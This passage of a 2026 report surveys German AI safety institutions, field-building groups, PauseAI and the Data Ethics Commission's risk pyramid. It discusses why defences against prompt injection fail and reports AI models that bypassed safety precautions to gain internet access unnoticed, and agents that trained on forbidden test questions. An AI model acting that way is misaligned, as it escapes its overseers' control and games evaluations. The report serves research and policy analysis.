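Greshake and colleagues considered the obvious defences and found a problem with each. Developers can train a model to resist known tricks, but attackers then find new ones. They can also filter instructions out of fetched text before it reaches the main model. However, a filter that can interpret instructions well may itself be manipulated by them, while a simpler one may miss disguised instructions, such as the encoded one the researchers got Bing Chat to follow. A third option is to have a second model supervise the first without reading the fetched text. The supervisor could detect an obvious scam but not a false summary, because checking the summary would mean reading the source, which could expose it to the hidden text too. The researchers found it hard to imagine a foolproof solution.

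Another approach is to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. The email worm had to read messages from strangers, look up contacts and send mail. If the assistant cannot send anything until its user approves, the worm stops there, whatever the hidden text has done to the model. The approval step does not detect attacks or depend on detecting them. However, it makes the assistant less useful, and users who approve forty messages a day will soon approve them without looking.

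Millions of people have nevertheless given their passwords, email and calendars to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to the *Notes* of COAI Research, a non-profit in Nuremberg. Unlike the mock assistant of 2023, OpenClaw had access to real contacts. When Sigurd Schacht of COAI Research wrote about it in February 2026, it had collected 147,000 stars on the software platform GitHub in under two weeks.

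By October 2026, 420 scientists, including Rebekka Burkholz and Thorsten Eisenhofer of CISPA, had signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which favours containment. The letter responds to AI models breaking out of poorly secured test environments and into other organisations' systems, but its advice also fits prompt injection. It recommends that developers disconnect models with strong hacking abilities from the internet by default. For models that stay connected, the letter says the range of permitted actions should depend on how well people can predict what the model will do, which the signatories say is not very well at present. These measures don't require a model that can reliably recognise malicious instructions, and more than three years after the Saarbrücken paper it would be unwise to plan on having one.

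### ELSA, a European network run from Saarbrücken

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, partly funded the prompt injection paper. The research network ran from September 2022 to August 2026, and CISPA coordinated it under Mario Fritz, another of the paper's authors. It began with 26 institutions and companies, including the Max Planck Society, ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford. The EU contributed about €7.5 million, and Britain and Switzerland another €2.5 million, according to Theobald's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center*. Fifteen members joined later, bringing the network to more than 40 institutions, according to Modena ELLIS Unit's *ELSA Network Expands with Fifteen New Members*.

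The network set itself three technical problems: guarantees of robustness, ways for several parties to train a model together without exposing their data, and human control over AI systems. The first of these shows both how far mathematics can take AI safety and where it stops. Fritz and three co-authors used a method called randomised smoothing in a 2025 paper that Angelov (2026), in *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, lists among ELSA's results. In its basic form, a tester adds random noise to a picture many times, lets an image classifier label each noisy copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. If a large enough majority agrees, no small change to the picture can alter that answer. The guarantee holds for every change smaller than

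radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. This is small for a whole picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and spreading a total change of 0.32 evenly over them moves each by about a fifth of one step on the usual scale of 256.

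The guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it depends on a meaningful measure of what counts as a "small" change. Someone who plants instructions in a document can add an entire paragraph, and there is no agreed way to measure how much a malicious paragraph differs from an innocent one. Such certificates therefore offer little protection against prompt injection.

More than 220 papers acknowledge ELSA's support, according to *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* (Engel, 2025). The network's budget comes to roughly €45,000 per paper, even if nothing was spent on anything else, so other funders must have paid for much of the research. ELSA's own contribution was to connect people. It paid for research visits, ran summer schools and a platform for comparing methods, and gave twelve small companies €60,000 each. In the first round,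 81 companies applied for this money and six got it, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

Members of the network, which has its roots in machine learning and computer security, also advised the EU's AI Office. Angelov lists a panel at one of the Office's workshops on loss of control, the subject that most worries the catastrophic-risk camp, and a talk at another on what the developers of general-purpose models have failed to learn from cybersecurity.

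The German research ministry funds the successor, ELSIS. Fritz also coordinates ELSIS, which has more than 40 associated institutions, according to CISPA's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Technology Forecasting, Foresight & Trustworthy AI Policy*. Its staff are to publish two forecasts of AI capabilities and threats, write at least four policy papers, and keep in regular contact with the AI Office and the new German safety institute. Saarbrücken also bid to host that institute.

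### The audit of CISPA

On 2 June 2026 the research ministry raised the prospect of a permanent funding increase of about €45 million a year for CISPA. On 22 June founding director Michael Backes had to step back from his duties, and CISPA paused its cooperation with China. Both dates come from questions that members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, put to the government. Press reports later said the security authorities had concluded that CISPA had failed to dispel basic security concerns. The members also asked whether the ministry had known of this assessment when it raised the prospect of more funding.

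CISPA was accused of neglecting security in its projects with China, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Prüfer* (2026). On 23 September, research minister Dorothee Bär presented the first results of a special audit. Sensitive findings could have leaked at any time, but Bär could neither confirm nor rule out that any had, according to Bundestag's *Bär stellt erste Ergebnisse der CISPA-Sonderprüfung vor* (2026). The full audit report remains confidential. News that Backes was leaving CISPA altogether came on 24 September, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026).

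The federal government and Saarland are reorganising the centre and moving power from its management to its public owners, according to Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer (2026) in *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit*. They quote Backes's reply that exchanging information with chosen partners is the main purpose of science and not a breach of anything. They also quote the science journalist Jan-Martin Wiarda, who sees an unpublished ten-point plan for research security as an attack on the autonomy of research institutions.

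Backes is right about published work. Greshake and colleagues told OpenAI and Microsoft about the weakness and then released their mock assistants and all their attack prompts, because defenders cannot test against an attack they have never seen. An audit of leaks, however, concerns unpublished findings and other people's secrets, and a centre that advises others on protecting data should protect its own well. The risk for AI safety is that new rules fail to distinguish published work from confidential material. If a group needs political approval before it works with foreign researchers or publishes an attack, the next paper like the 2023 one may come from somewhere else.

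### Four other centres

When the first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, DFKI's head, Antonio Krüger, called for more investment in safety technology and for policies that promote innovation, and warned against relying on regulation alone to contain the risks (DFKI, 2025). Such a policy would also bring money to institutes like Krüger's, but that does not make it wrong. Prompt injection, for example, would remain a problem even if a law banned it.

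The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has an Institute for AI Safety and Security with sites in Sankt Augustin and Ulm. It works on AI that complies with technical standards, the security of shared data services, and autonomous vehicles and logistics, according to DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*. This is close to the engineering sense of "safety", in which a machine must meet a standard before people may rely on it. The institute's name resembles that of the new state institute, but its stated tasks do not include testing the most advanced general-purpose models.

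At the University of Stuttgart, Thilo Hagendorff's group works directly on models that might mislead people. Hagendorff's *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) was an early paper on testing language models for deception. In February 2026 the group won funding from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, two American funders that also support Tübingen researchers. The group will study deceptive behaviour in agents and ways to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, according to the university's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026).

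The group has also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One common interpretation is that the model picks up something like a bad character from them. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) casts doubt on this interpretation. It reports an experiment in which models trained on harmless but unusual preferences answered eight open-ended questions 150 times each, and a second AI model scored the answers for coherence and alignment.

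| Training data | Coherent answers, of 1,200 | Misaligned answers | Share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 918 | 54 | 5.88% |
| Scatological preferences | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% |

An earlier study had found a misalignment rate of 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. If odd but harmless tastes do as much damage as malicious code, the malice in the code can hardly be the whole explanation. A developer can remove malicious examples from the training data, but would find it much harder to remove everything unusual. The rates depend on the threshold the researchers chose. They counted an answer as misaligned if the judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

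COAI Research, Schacht's non-profit, is tiny compared with the other centres. Its fundraising goal for 2026 was €210,000, enough for two doctoral posts at €90,000 each and €30,000 of running costs, according to COAI Research's *Help keep humanity in charge of AI development*. The yearly increase that the ministry held out to CISPA is more than 200 times that amount. COAI wants to detect when agents hide their abilities or manipulate their own training, and to trace how models reach decisions. It also studies how people's expertise and judgement change when they work with AI. One of its analyses, which is useful but far removed from detecting deception by models, estimates how exposed the German labour market is to AI, covering 44 million workers in 266 occupations, according to COAI Research's *Human-Compatible AI*.

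### Security methods and models with unwanted goals

Prompt injection involves a human attacker, but people who worry about catastrophic risk are more concerned about a model that pursues an unwanted goal on its own because its training went wrong. This worry stopped being purely theoretical for the German press in the summer of 2026. At an August briefing for journalists, the host described models that had bypassed safety precautions and gained internet access unnoticed in order to solve test tasks, according to Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026).

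Many security researchers would treat such incidents as an ordinary failure of containment. On this view, one of two that the open letter sets out, the companies neglected standard practice and stronger barriers would have prevented the damage. There is a good argument for it, since a bank does not need to know why a clerk might steal before it requires two signatures on a large transfer. Access limits, logs and isolated test environments work in the same way on a model, whether its goal came from a hidden paragraph or from its training. Greshake and colleagues also thought in 2023 that attacks deserved attention first, because they were possible with existing technology and attackers had a reason to carry them out. They accepted that "futuristic risks" such as power-seeking were also worth evaluating.

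The other answer is to make the model itself more predictable. Hagendorff and Abdelnabi both study whether models detect that they are being tested, which can make a good test result misleading. The British government is paying for five full-time researchers at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen to study this problem for two years, according to the institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*. Filters are also much less useful when the fault lies in the trained model, because there is no foreign text to find.

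The signatories of the open letter, who include Yoshua Bengio and many security specialists, want both stronger containment and more alignment research. They are probably right, because some security methods carry over to AI better than others. Limits on what a model can do still work when nobody understands its goals, while tests and filters depend much more on correctly identifying where the danger comes from. But even strict limits only stop actions that the task does not require. The agents in Tübingen that trained on forbidden test questions used the web access and the freedom to choose data that they had been given for the job, so no sandbox that let them do the job would have stopped them.

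## AI Safety Berlin, Safe AI Germany and the local groups

The research groups in Tübingen and Saarbrücken recruit people who have already chosen to work on AI. Several small groups, run mostly by volunteers, try to reach people earlier and interest them in the risks of the most advanced systems. They call this field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on a problem. Many of the organisers know one another through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. The movement has long treated AI as a possible source of catastrophe.

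### Meetups and rented desks in Berlin

AI Safety Berlin is a network of people in research, policy and field-building. Manuel Allgaier runs it with a few others, who sign its invitations as Alex, Trevor and Julian. Allgaier and a co-organiser called Guy hosted its earliest known event, an open meetup, around February 2025. It drew 43 people for a talk, questions, announcements and open discussion, according to AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Meetup*. AI Safety Berlin's *Berlin AI Safety Meetup March 2025* (2025) announced a discussion of the new paper on emergent misalignment, an effect that Hagendorff's group in Stuttgart later studied too.

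The group also holds coworking days. It rents desks at the Cambridge Innovation Center, a shared office building, beside the Berlin node of the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports work on AI for science and safety. People work from ten until six, introduce themselves at one, buy their own lunch for about €10 and stay for a talk or workshop, according to AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC*. Newcomers are welcome. The gatherings are small, with 22 people (AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Machwerk*) and 12 (AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @Machwerk*) listed for two similar days at another venue. These figures come from an event platform and may include people who registered but did not attend.

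A much larger crowd, 206 people, came to AI Safety Berlin's 2026 event *Getting European AI Right* at the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin. A student group, the Hertie AI Policy Initiative, co-hosted it. The guests questioned Philip Fox of the think tank KIRA and Maximilian Negele, who both co-wrote *Europe 2031*, a widely reported scenario of Europe's decline, and then moved to discussion tables. Many of the guests may have come out of concern for Europe's economy, so the turnout is weak evidence that AI safety itself can draw a crowd this large in Berlin.

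Some of the group's work is less public. In *AI Governance Berlin*, Allgaier and Hecker invited professionals to an evening where they could ask for career advice or test an idea on colleagues. The speaker at AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI* came from a campaign organisation that was expanding to Germany. A think-tank researcher or doctoral student who knows nobody else in the field may well gain more from meeting people at a small event than from attending a large lecture.

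According to AI Safety Berlin, the group grew partly by running a forum with BlueDot Impact, which offers online courses on AI safety, and by inviting members of EA Berlin, the local effective altruism group. Allgaier had previously organised for effective altruism, and the Centre for Effective Altruism approved all the funding applications Allgaier made between 2019 and 2022 for EA Berlin, EA Germany and a conference in Berlin. Allgaier is no longer affiliated with EA Germany.

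### A national organisation with one full-time worker

Jessica Pu Wang started Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) in January 2026. Wang, a mathematician, had previously helped the research group Epoch AI organise FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI.

SAIGE's theory of change is that some of the many engineers, scientists and lawyers Germany trains will move into AI safety if they get training, a mentor and contacts. It believes nearly all of them now take ordinary jobs because nobody has shown them how to use their skills in the field. SAIGE counts three kinds of result as success: a job or fellowship at an established organisation, the founding of a new one, and unpaid work such as advising politicians or giving educational talks. It also argues that Germany has unusual political weight, and calls the country the swing vote on the AI Act.

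Its main programme is the incubator, a three-month online course in which participants learn the basics and then work on a project under a mentor. SAIGE received 69 "mentorship applications" for spring 2026 and accepted 22, or 32%. These seem to have come from prospective mentors, because SAIGE's advisers assessed the projects and the call for mentors closed on 26 February. *Incubator (Spring 2026)* (2026), the advertisement for participants, gives a deadline of 22 March. SAIGE therefore had more offers of supervision than it could use, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure how many students wanted a place or how good they were.

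SAIGE also has a "Pivot Track" for mid-career professionals, which had received 43 applications by late February. Its online launch on 4 March, announced in BlueDot Impact's *Launch*, attracted nearly 300 registrations. The first in-person meeting, SAIGE's *Talent Needs in AI Safety* (2026), took place at the Foresight Institute in Berlin on 28 April. Tilman Räuker of Pivotal Research, which runs research fellowships, told the 85 attendees which skills different employers lack.

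In March 2026 Wang was paying for all of this herself. She had appealed for money on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, where projects go ahead only if they raise a minimum sum. At her request, the site lowered the minimum from $50,000 to $5,000. The technical lead agreed to work unpaid. Wang was the only full-time worker for the first six months, and Johannes Koch had joined her by autumn, according to comments under SAIGE's appeal.

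SAIGE's more expensive plans, including a retreat for local organisers every six months, a national conference and the founding of a registered association, depended on funding. SAIGE now also wants to set up a residential fellowship in Berlin, according to Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang* (2026). The institute lists Wang's project under its 2026 work on decentralised and cooperative AI but does not state a sum. The institute's claim that Germany had no dedicated home for AI safety talent and research before 2026 is too strong, since two of the Tübingen groups began work in autumn 2025.

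The appeal lists ways SAIGE could fail. Wang might burn out. The participants might not be good enough for the leading laboratories and fellowships and might return to ordinary technology jobs, in which case SAIGE would have wasted its donors' money. The comments below the appeal praise Wang's energy, and much of the praise comes from people who know her. The comments contain no figures on how many people finished the first incubator or what they did next.

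### Saarbrücken's student group and others like it

SAIGE took the design of its incubator from AI Safety Saarland, a student-led group at Saarland University. The group's founder, Manon Kempermann, was writing a thesis on how to provoke and detect misaligned behaviour in AI agents. The group runs a research programme, a fellowship and public events, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, spoke at one of its semester openings, according to AI Safety Saarland. A talk that Kempermann organised with Anthropic drew more than 300 people. She then led SAIGE's national incubator.

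The original had advantages that are hard to copy. Saarbrücken has CISPA and a Max Planck institute for software systems, so interested students can find a supervisor nearby. Adam Dziedzic of CISPA joined a panel at *Semester Kickoff*, an event at the university on 16 April 2026, where the topics included how AI safety differs from AI security and AI ethics. In a city without such institutes, mentors have to work remotely, and contact may end with the project.

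Aachen and Tübingen have groups too. At the University of Bonn, Florian Mai's alignment research group started a reading group in February 2025, according to the mAI alignment lab. In March 2026 SAIGE was helping people set up new city groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg. An update a few weeks earlier had listed Kassel instead of Nuremberg. Student groups often depend on one or two people and can disappear when those people graduate, which is the best argument for a national body that keeps the contacts, course materials and accounts.

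Local organisers mostly wanted such a body. Jonathan Mannhart, who runs a local group, commented on SAIGE's appeal that there is often a gap between attending a reading group and changing career. Martin Milbradt, a community builder in Berlin, asked for material in German as well. SAIGE had twelve volunteer translators by then but nobody to coordinate a large project.

### How much German talent reaches the field

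SAIGE claims that "virtually none" of Germany's best technical talent goes into "AGI safety". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual work. In support, SAIGE says that science, technology, engineering and mathematics make up 35% of master's degrees in Germany, the highest share in the EU, where the average is 25%. It also counts about 300,000 students a year in these subjects and more than 110,000 in law, and notes that mechanical engineering employs 1.3 million people.

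There are many people to recruit, but these numbers don't measure how many already work on AI safety, so they can't establish that the share is close to zero. A tiny share might not be a problem anyway. If one in a thousand of those 300,000 students went into the field, that would be 300 people a year, probably far more than AI safety employers in Germany could hire. The share also depends on which work counts as AI safety. Someone at CISPA who studies prompt injection is working on a problem that matters for advanced agents, but might not appear in a count of "AGI safety" researchers.

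SAIGE thinks the share is low because people lack "the context and infrastructure", but some of them may know the arguments and disagree, and others may want a permanent job in a city where no AI safety organisation offers one. Robert Kralisch, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, supports SAIGE but said that German culture discourages people from taking career risks. Two other supporters wrote that people leave Germany to do this work abroad, and one of them called the brain drain massive. If they are right, some German talent does reach the field, in London or San Francisco, and more training would send more people there. SAIGE would still count that as a success, because it wants people from Germany to influence AI wherever they live, but a German ministry looking for staff would not benefit.

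The best German figures on outcomes come from an older programme, AIS Collab Germany. It ran a mostly online introductory course of about eight weeks, with weekly discussion groups, and published results for two rounds.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least one session | 63 | 60 |
| Completed the course | 30 | 38 |
| Submitted a project | fewer than 5 | 2 |
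| Answered the feedback survey | about 18 | about 8 |
| Would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety | about 50% | about 25% |
| Planned or were considering a career in the field | about 25% | about 25% |

Only eight people answered the survey behind the encouraging figures in the last two rows, so a quarter means two people. Even if those eight were a random sample of a large group, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 65%, at 95% confidence, and people who liked a course are more likely to fill in its survey. AIS Collab Germany itself calls the results indicative. The answers also record only intentions, and a student who plans a career in AI safety may well be working in another field a year later.

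On the other hand, the course took only nine to ten hours of organisers' and moderators' time per graduate. If only one graduate in ten entered the field because of the course, that would be about 100 hours of mostly volunteer work per person, which seems worthwhile. These data don't show whether the real figure is one in ten or one in a hundred. AIS Collab Germany recommended a follow-up survey after three months, and the question is simple enough that SAIGE could ask every applicant.

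Three months is too short for most career changes, so SAIGE would need to ask participants again after a year or two. It should also ask applicants about their plans before the course starts, and report paid jobs separately from talks and unpaid advice. Otherwise one evening lecture would count as much as a permanent post. A comparison group matters most. Suppose that 10 of 40 participants find work in AI safety, and so do 8 of 40 similar applicants whom SAIGE turned away for lack of space. The incubator would then have added about two people to the field, rather than the ten suggested by counting only participants.

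SAIGE's remedy for a low success rate could make this worse. It plans to interview applicants about "value alignment" so that it accepts people who already share its concerns. More of them will probably enter the field, but more of them would have done so without help. An incubator could have the largest effect on good engineers who have never thought about AI safety, and they might do badly in such an interview.

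### PauseAI in the street and in the Bundestag

PauseAI, an international campaign, wants governments to stop the development of the most powerful AI systems until somebody can show that they are safe. Its German branch entered the federal lobbying register on 28 January 2026 with 101 members, according to Lobbyregister's *PauseAI Germany* (2026). It reported no spending on lobbying in 2025 and no full-time lobbying posts, and named seven people who lobby for it. It demands a ban under international law on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that states could lift only with broad scientific consensus and strong public support. It also wants an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs.

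The organisation took part in coordinated protests in thirteen countries, including Germany, in May 2024, according to PauseAI. When PauseAI demonstrated in Berlin in September 2026, after the heads of large AI companies had warned of superintelligence, the rally was still one of the first of its kind in Germany, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026). The newspaper profiled Benjamin Schmidt, one of the two leaders, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign.

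On 1 November, the day before the government's digital summit, about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). More than twice as many people went to the *Europe 2031* evening. In February, more than 300 people had marched in London. PauseAI (2026), which organised the march with other groups, called it the largest protest ever focused on AI.

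PauseAI has done better with letters than with rallies. An appeal for an AI safety treaty, published before the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, has been signed by 153 professors, including the mathematician and Fields medallist Peter Scholze. PauseAI Deutschland also reports 15 local groups and contact with more than 100 offices in the 630-member Bundestag, though "contact" could mean anything from an unanswered email to a long meeting. In September, digital minister Karsten Wildberger proposed an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy. This is close to one of PauseAI's demands, but there is no evidence that he got the idea from the campaign. By November, the British House of Commons had a bill against superintelligence, but the Bundestag did not.

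Some of the campaigners are also field-builders. SAIGE announced Simon Skade, PauseAI Germany's other leader, as a speaker. Evander Hammer, one of the seven registered lobbyists, had worked on AI Safety Collab and publicly supported SAIGE's appeal. This overlap is natural in such a small community, but a civil servant or an engineer who comes to a careers event may assume that everyone there wants a ban, and a researcher who works closely with AI companies may prefer to stay away.

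### Whether to organise apart from effective altruism

Outsiders may draw a similar conclusion about effective altruism. SAIGE's listed advisers include the directors of the movement's British and Swiss organisations and a student organiser from Aachen. The movement's opportunities board advertised the incubator and listed "Building effective altruism" among its cause areas. Wang met several of her supporters at the movement's conferences.

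People who want a separate field argue that a computer scientist should be able to work on AI safety without taking a position on how to give to charity. An effective altruism conference is hard to advertise to such a person as an AI safety conference. AIS Collab Germany recommended recruiting beyond the movement's networks, for example in computer science and political science departments. Another problem is the movement's reputation, which suffered badly in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. A court later convicted FTX's founder, a major donor to the movement, of fraud. Some effective altruists also favour separation because they fear that local groups talk about AI so much that people who would rather work on global health or animal welfare leave.

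The case for keeping AI safety within effective altruism is mostly practical. The movement already has conferences, offices, experienced organisers and donors who take catastrophic AI risk seriously. A separate field would have to build and pay for its own, and SAIGE's first months show how hard that is. Effective altruism also attracts people willing to give up a secure career for a cause, and such people are rare in Germany. A new name would not end the existing connections either. If journalists discovered that a supposedly independent group got its advisers and most of its money from effective altruism, the group would look worse than if it had said so at the start.

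German AI safety groups are partly separate from the effective altruism movement. AI Safety Berlin and SAIGE have their own names and programmes but share people and contacts with it. SAIGE plans a national conference that resembles the movement's conferences but deals only with AI safety. This partial separation seems sensible as long as the groups are open about their funders and advisers. It works in practice if they attract people with no earlier connection to effective altruism, which they could find out with a question on the application form.

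Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) worries that German engineers hear *Sicherheit* and think of data protection or TÜV, the technical inspection bodies, and expect dull compliance work. It plans to start with reliability engineering and formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified, and then introduce catastrophic risk. Many engineers would probably find this more convincing than an introduction through moral philosophy. But it could backfire if they apply for a course on reliable systems and find that the organisers mainly want to discuss human extinction.

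## The Data Ethics Commission and the Bundestag inquiry on AI, 2018 to 2020

Most of the groups that now recruit or campaign on AI safety in Germany started after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the official debate about rules for AI is older. In the summer of 2018 the federal government appointed a Data Ethics Commission, and the Bundestag set up its own inquiry, made up of politicians and outside experts. Both had finished by the end of October 2020, when few people outside research had used a large language model.

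### Sixteen members and one year

The government appointed the ethics commission on 18 July 2018 and gave it a year to propose ethical guidelines and specific measures on algorithmic decisions, AI and data. Five of the 16 members were law professors, including Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna, who chaired the commission with the medical ethicist Christiane Woopen. Other members included Wolfgang Wahlster, an AI expert from DFKI; Paul Nemitz, an official at the European Commission; the federal data protection commissioner; the president of the Federation of German Industries (BDI); and the head of the consumer federation vzbv.

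The Data Ethics Commission's members met for at least two days every month, according to FIfF, an association of computer professionals. Members from different disciplines used the same words for different things, and the deadline left little time to sort this out. Marit Hansen, a member and the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, recalled in *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2021) that they kept rewording the text until everyone found it acceptable, and that nobody filed a dissenting vote. The president of Germany's main industry federation, who was also a member, therefore backed the report, which the digital industry attacked on the day it came out.

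The Data Ethics Commission published its final report on 23 October 2019. The report ran to 240 pages, according to Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019). Its first 35 recommendations concern data and the other 40 concern "algorithmic systems". The members preferred this term to "AI" because they regarded AI as only one kind of algorithmic system, and one that raises much the same ethical and legal questions as the others.

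In the summary of its *Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission*, the commission called for an EU regulation on algorithmic systems and a national centre of expertise to help the existing regulators. It wanted courts to use such systems only for peripheral tasks. It also rejected making highly autonomous systems legal persons that would be liable for the damage they cause. In its view, a bank that lets a machine check its customers' creditworthiness should be at least as liable for mistakes as if an employee had made them.

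### One pricing system on five levels

The proposal that attracted the most attention was the "criticality pyramid", which sorts systems into five levels by their potential for harm. An assessor would consider how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Severity depends on which rights are at stake and how many people the system affects. Likelihood depends partly on how much of a decision the machine makes and whether anyone can reverse that decision. The assessor may also consider whether the operator is a public authority or a company with market power.

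Hansen illustrated levels 2 to 4 with software that sets prices. One example for level 1, where only the ordinary rules for products apply, is a drinks vending machine.

An online shop that adjusts its prices to supply and demand, but charges every customer the same, is on level 2. The commission thought the potential for harm was usually small but no longer negligible, because such pricing could hide discrimination. For example, a delivery service might charge more in districts with few drivers, and those might be the poorer ones. At this level the shop would have to disclose that it uses an algorithm and publish a risk assessment, and regulators could check the system afterwards.

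If the shop starts setting a different price for each customer, its pricing system moves up to level 3, and a regulator might have to approve the system before use. If the shop also dominates its market, the system reaches level 4 because customers cannot easily go elsewhere. The shop might then have to publish the factors in its calculation and their weights, and give the regulator a live connection to the system.

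Level 5 means a complete or partial ban. Hansen's example is autonomous weapons, but a pricing system could plausibly fall under Level 5 too. The commission considered it indefensible to use data to target and exploit people's vulnerabilities, and a shop could design its software to find customers who are too desperate to refuse.

The software on levels 2 and 4 could be almost identical. The levels differ in how the shop uses it and how much power the shop has.

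### The risk classes of the AI Act

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had four classes of risk. They resemble the German levels most closely at the top and the bottom.

| German level | Duties the ethics commission had in mind | Nearest class in the 2021 proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no or negligible potential for harm | None beyond ordinary product rules | Minimal risk: no new duties | Almost none |
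| 2: some potential | Disclosure, a published risk assessment, later checks | Limited risk: disclosure, for example that the user is talking to a machine | No published risk assessment |
| 3: regular or significant potential | Possibly a licence before use | High risk: an assessment before sale | Most providers could do the assessment themselves |
| 4: serious potential | Possibly a live connection for the regulator and publication of the decision model | High risk: the same duties as for level 3 | No live connection, no publication of the model |
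| 5: untenable potential | Complete or partial ban | Unacceptable risk: ban | A short list of practices; military systems fell outside the law |

The two schemes also differ in method, which the table does not show. The ethics commission wanted lawmakers to define criteria by which anyone could work out a system's level. The European Commission instead listed the uses that counted as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants and scoring people's credit. With a list, a company can quickly see whether the rules apply to it, but a list has gaps. Personalised pricing was not on this one, so the shop that had reached level 4 under the German scheme would have had no special duties under the European proposal, however much of the market it controlled.

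The best documentary evidence of German influence is the European Commission's *Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020), the White Paper that prepared the law. It names the five-level scheme, among several national initiatives, in an argument that Europe needed common rules before its member states adopted different ones. Officials in Brussels therefore knew of the scheme, but the White Paper proposed only two classes, high-risk applications and all others.

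In her 2024 talk *Datenethikkommission revisited*, Wendehorst made the stronger claim that the EU's lawmakers had followed her commission's theoretical concepts, including the pyramid. She was well placed to know, but she was also judging her own work. Nemitz was a direct personal link to Brussels, although he worked in the European Commission's justice department, while the digital department drafted the Act.

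Graded schemes already existed elsewhere. Canada had one for assessing algorithms, and EU law had long sorted medical devices by risk. Ursula von der Leyen had also promised European legislation on AI in July 2019, three months before the German report came out. The proposal's rules for high-risk systems, with an assessment before sale and a CE mark, came from European product safety law and not from the pyramid. The German scheme probably helped make graded regulation a familiar option, but no document shows that anyone derived the four classes from the five levels.

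Members of the commission also disagreed about how well it had done. Wendehorst thought it could be satisfied, because lawmakers had addressed the great majority of its recommendations in some form. She added that most of the action had come from the EU, and that Germany had acted almost only where interest groups pushed hard. The consumer federation vzbv, whose director had helped to write the recommendations, found in its *Evaluierung* (2021) that the German government and the European Commission both fell clearly short of them. Both judgements can be right, since the proposal addressed the subject of level 2, for example, but dropped most of its duties.

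### What industry and civil society objected to

On the day the report appeared, Bitkom (2019), the association of Germany's digital companies, warned of a mania for regulation. The internet industry association eco (2019) complained of "regulatory fantasies" that would slow digitalisation. The following April, Bitkom published a much more detailed reply, *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020).

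Bitkom mocked the drinks machine example, asking whether everything more dangerous than a drinks machine would need supervision if that was the standard for a harmless system. The example deserved this criticism, though the members had explicitly left a large area free of special rules, and Hansen also put a spam filter on level 1. Bitkom went too far when it suggested that even washing machines and vending machines would need regulation.

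Bitkom made a better point about the boundaries between levels of potential harm. A company cannot easily tell "regular or significant" potential for harm from "serious" potential, yet the difference might decide whether it has to connect its system to a regulator. Bitkom also wanted any assessment to include the risk of leaving the decision to a person, who may be more biased than the machine. But its complaint that the scheme seemed to ignore the likelihood of harm was wrong, at least about the general method, which requires assessors to examine likelihood as one of two factors.

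Bitkom suggested three levels instead. The law would permit clearly harmless uses and ban clearly harmful ones. Everything in between would be legal with suitable technical and organisational safeguards. A company that followed its sector's code of conduct would be treated as if its system were harmless. This would be simpler, but the outcome would depend heavily on who writes the code of conduct. For example, a dominant online shop that personalises prices might, by following such a code, have no more duties than the owner of a drinks machine.

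Civil society groups were friendlier. AlgorithmWatch welcomed some of the ideas but had reservations about others, according to Fortune (2019). Hansen told the magazine that regulation also helps companies because it makes clear which guarantees to demand from their suppliers. Before publication, some data protection officials had worried that talk of ethics would weaken the law. The commission answered that ethical principles cannot replace regulation. BfDI's *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), a statement from the federal data protection commissioner's office, welcomed the result. The commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, had been one of the commission's 16 members.

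### The Bundestag's inquiry

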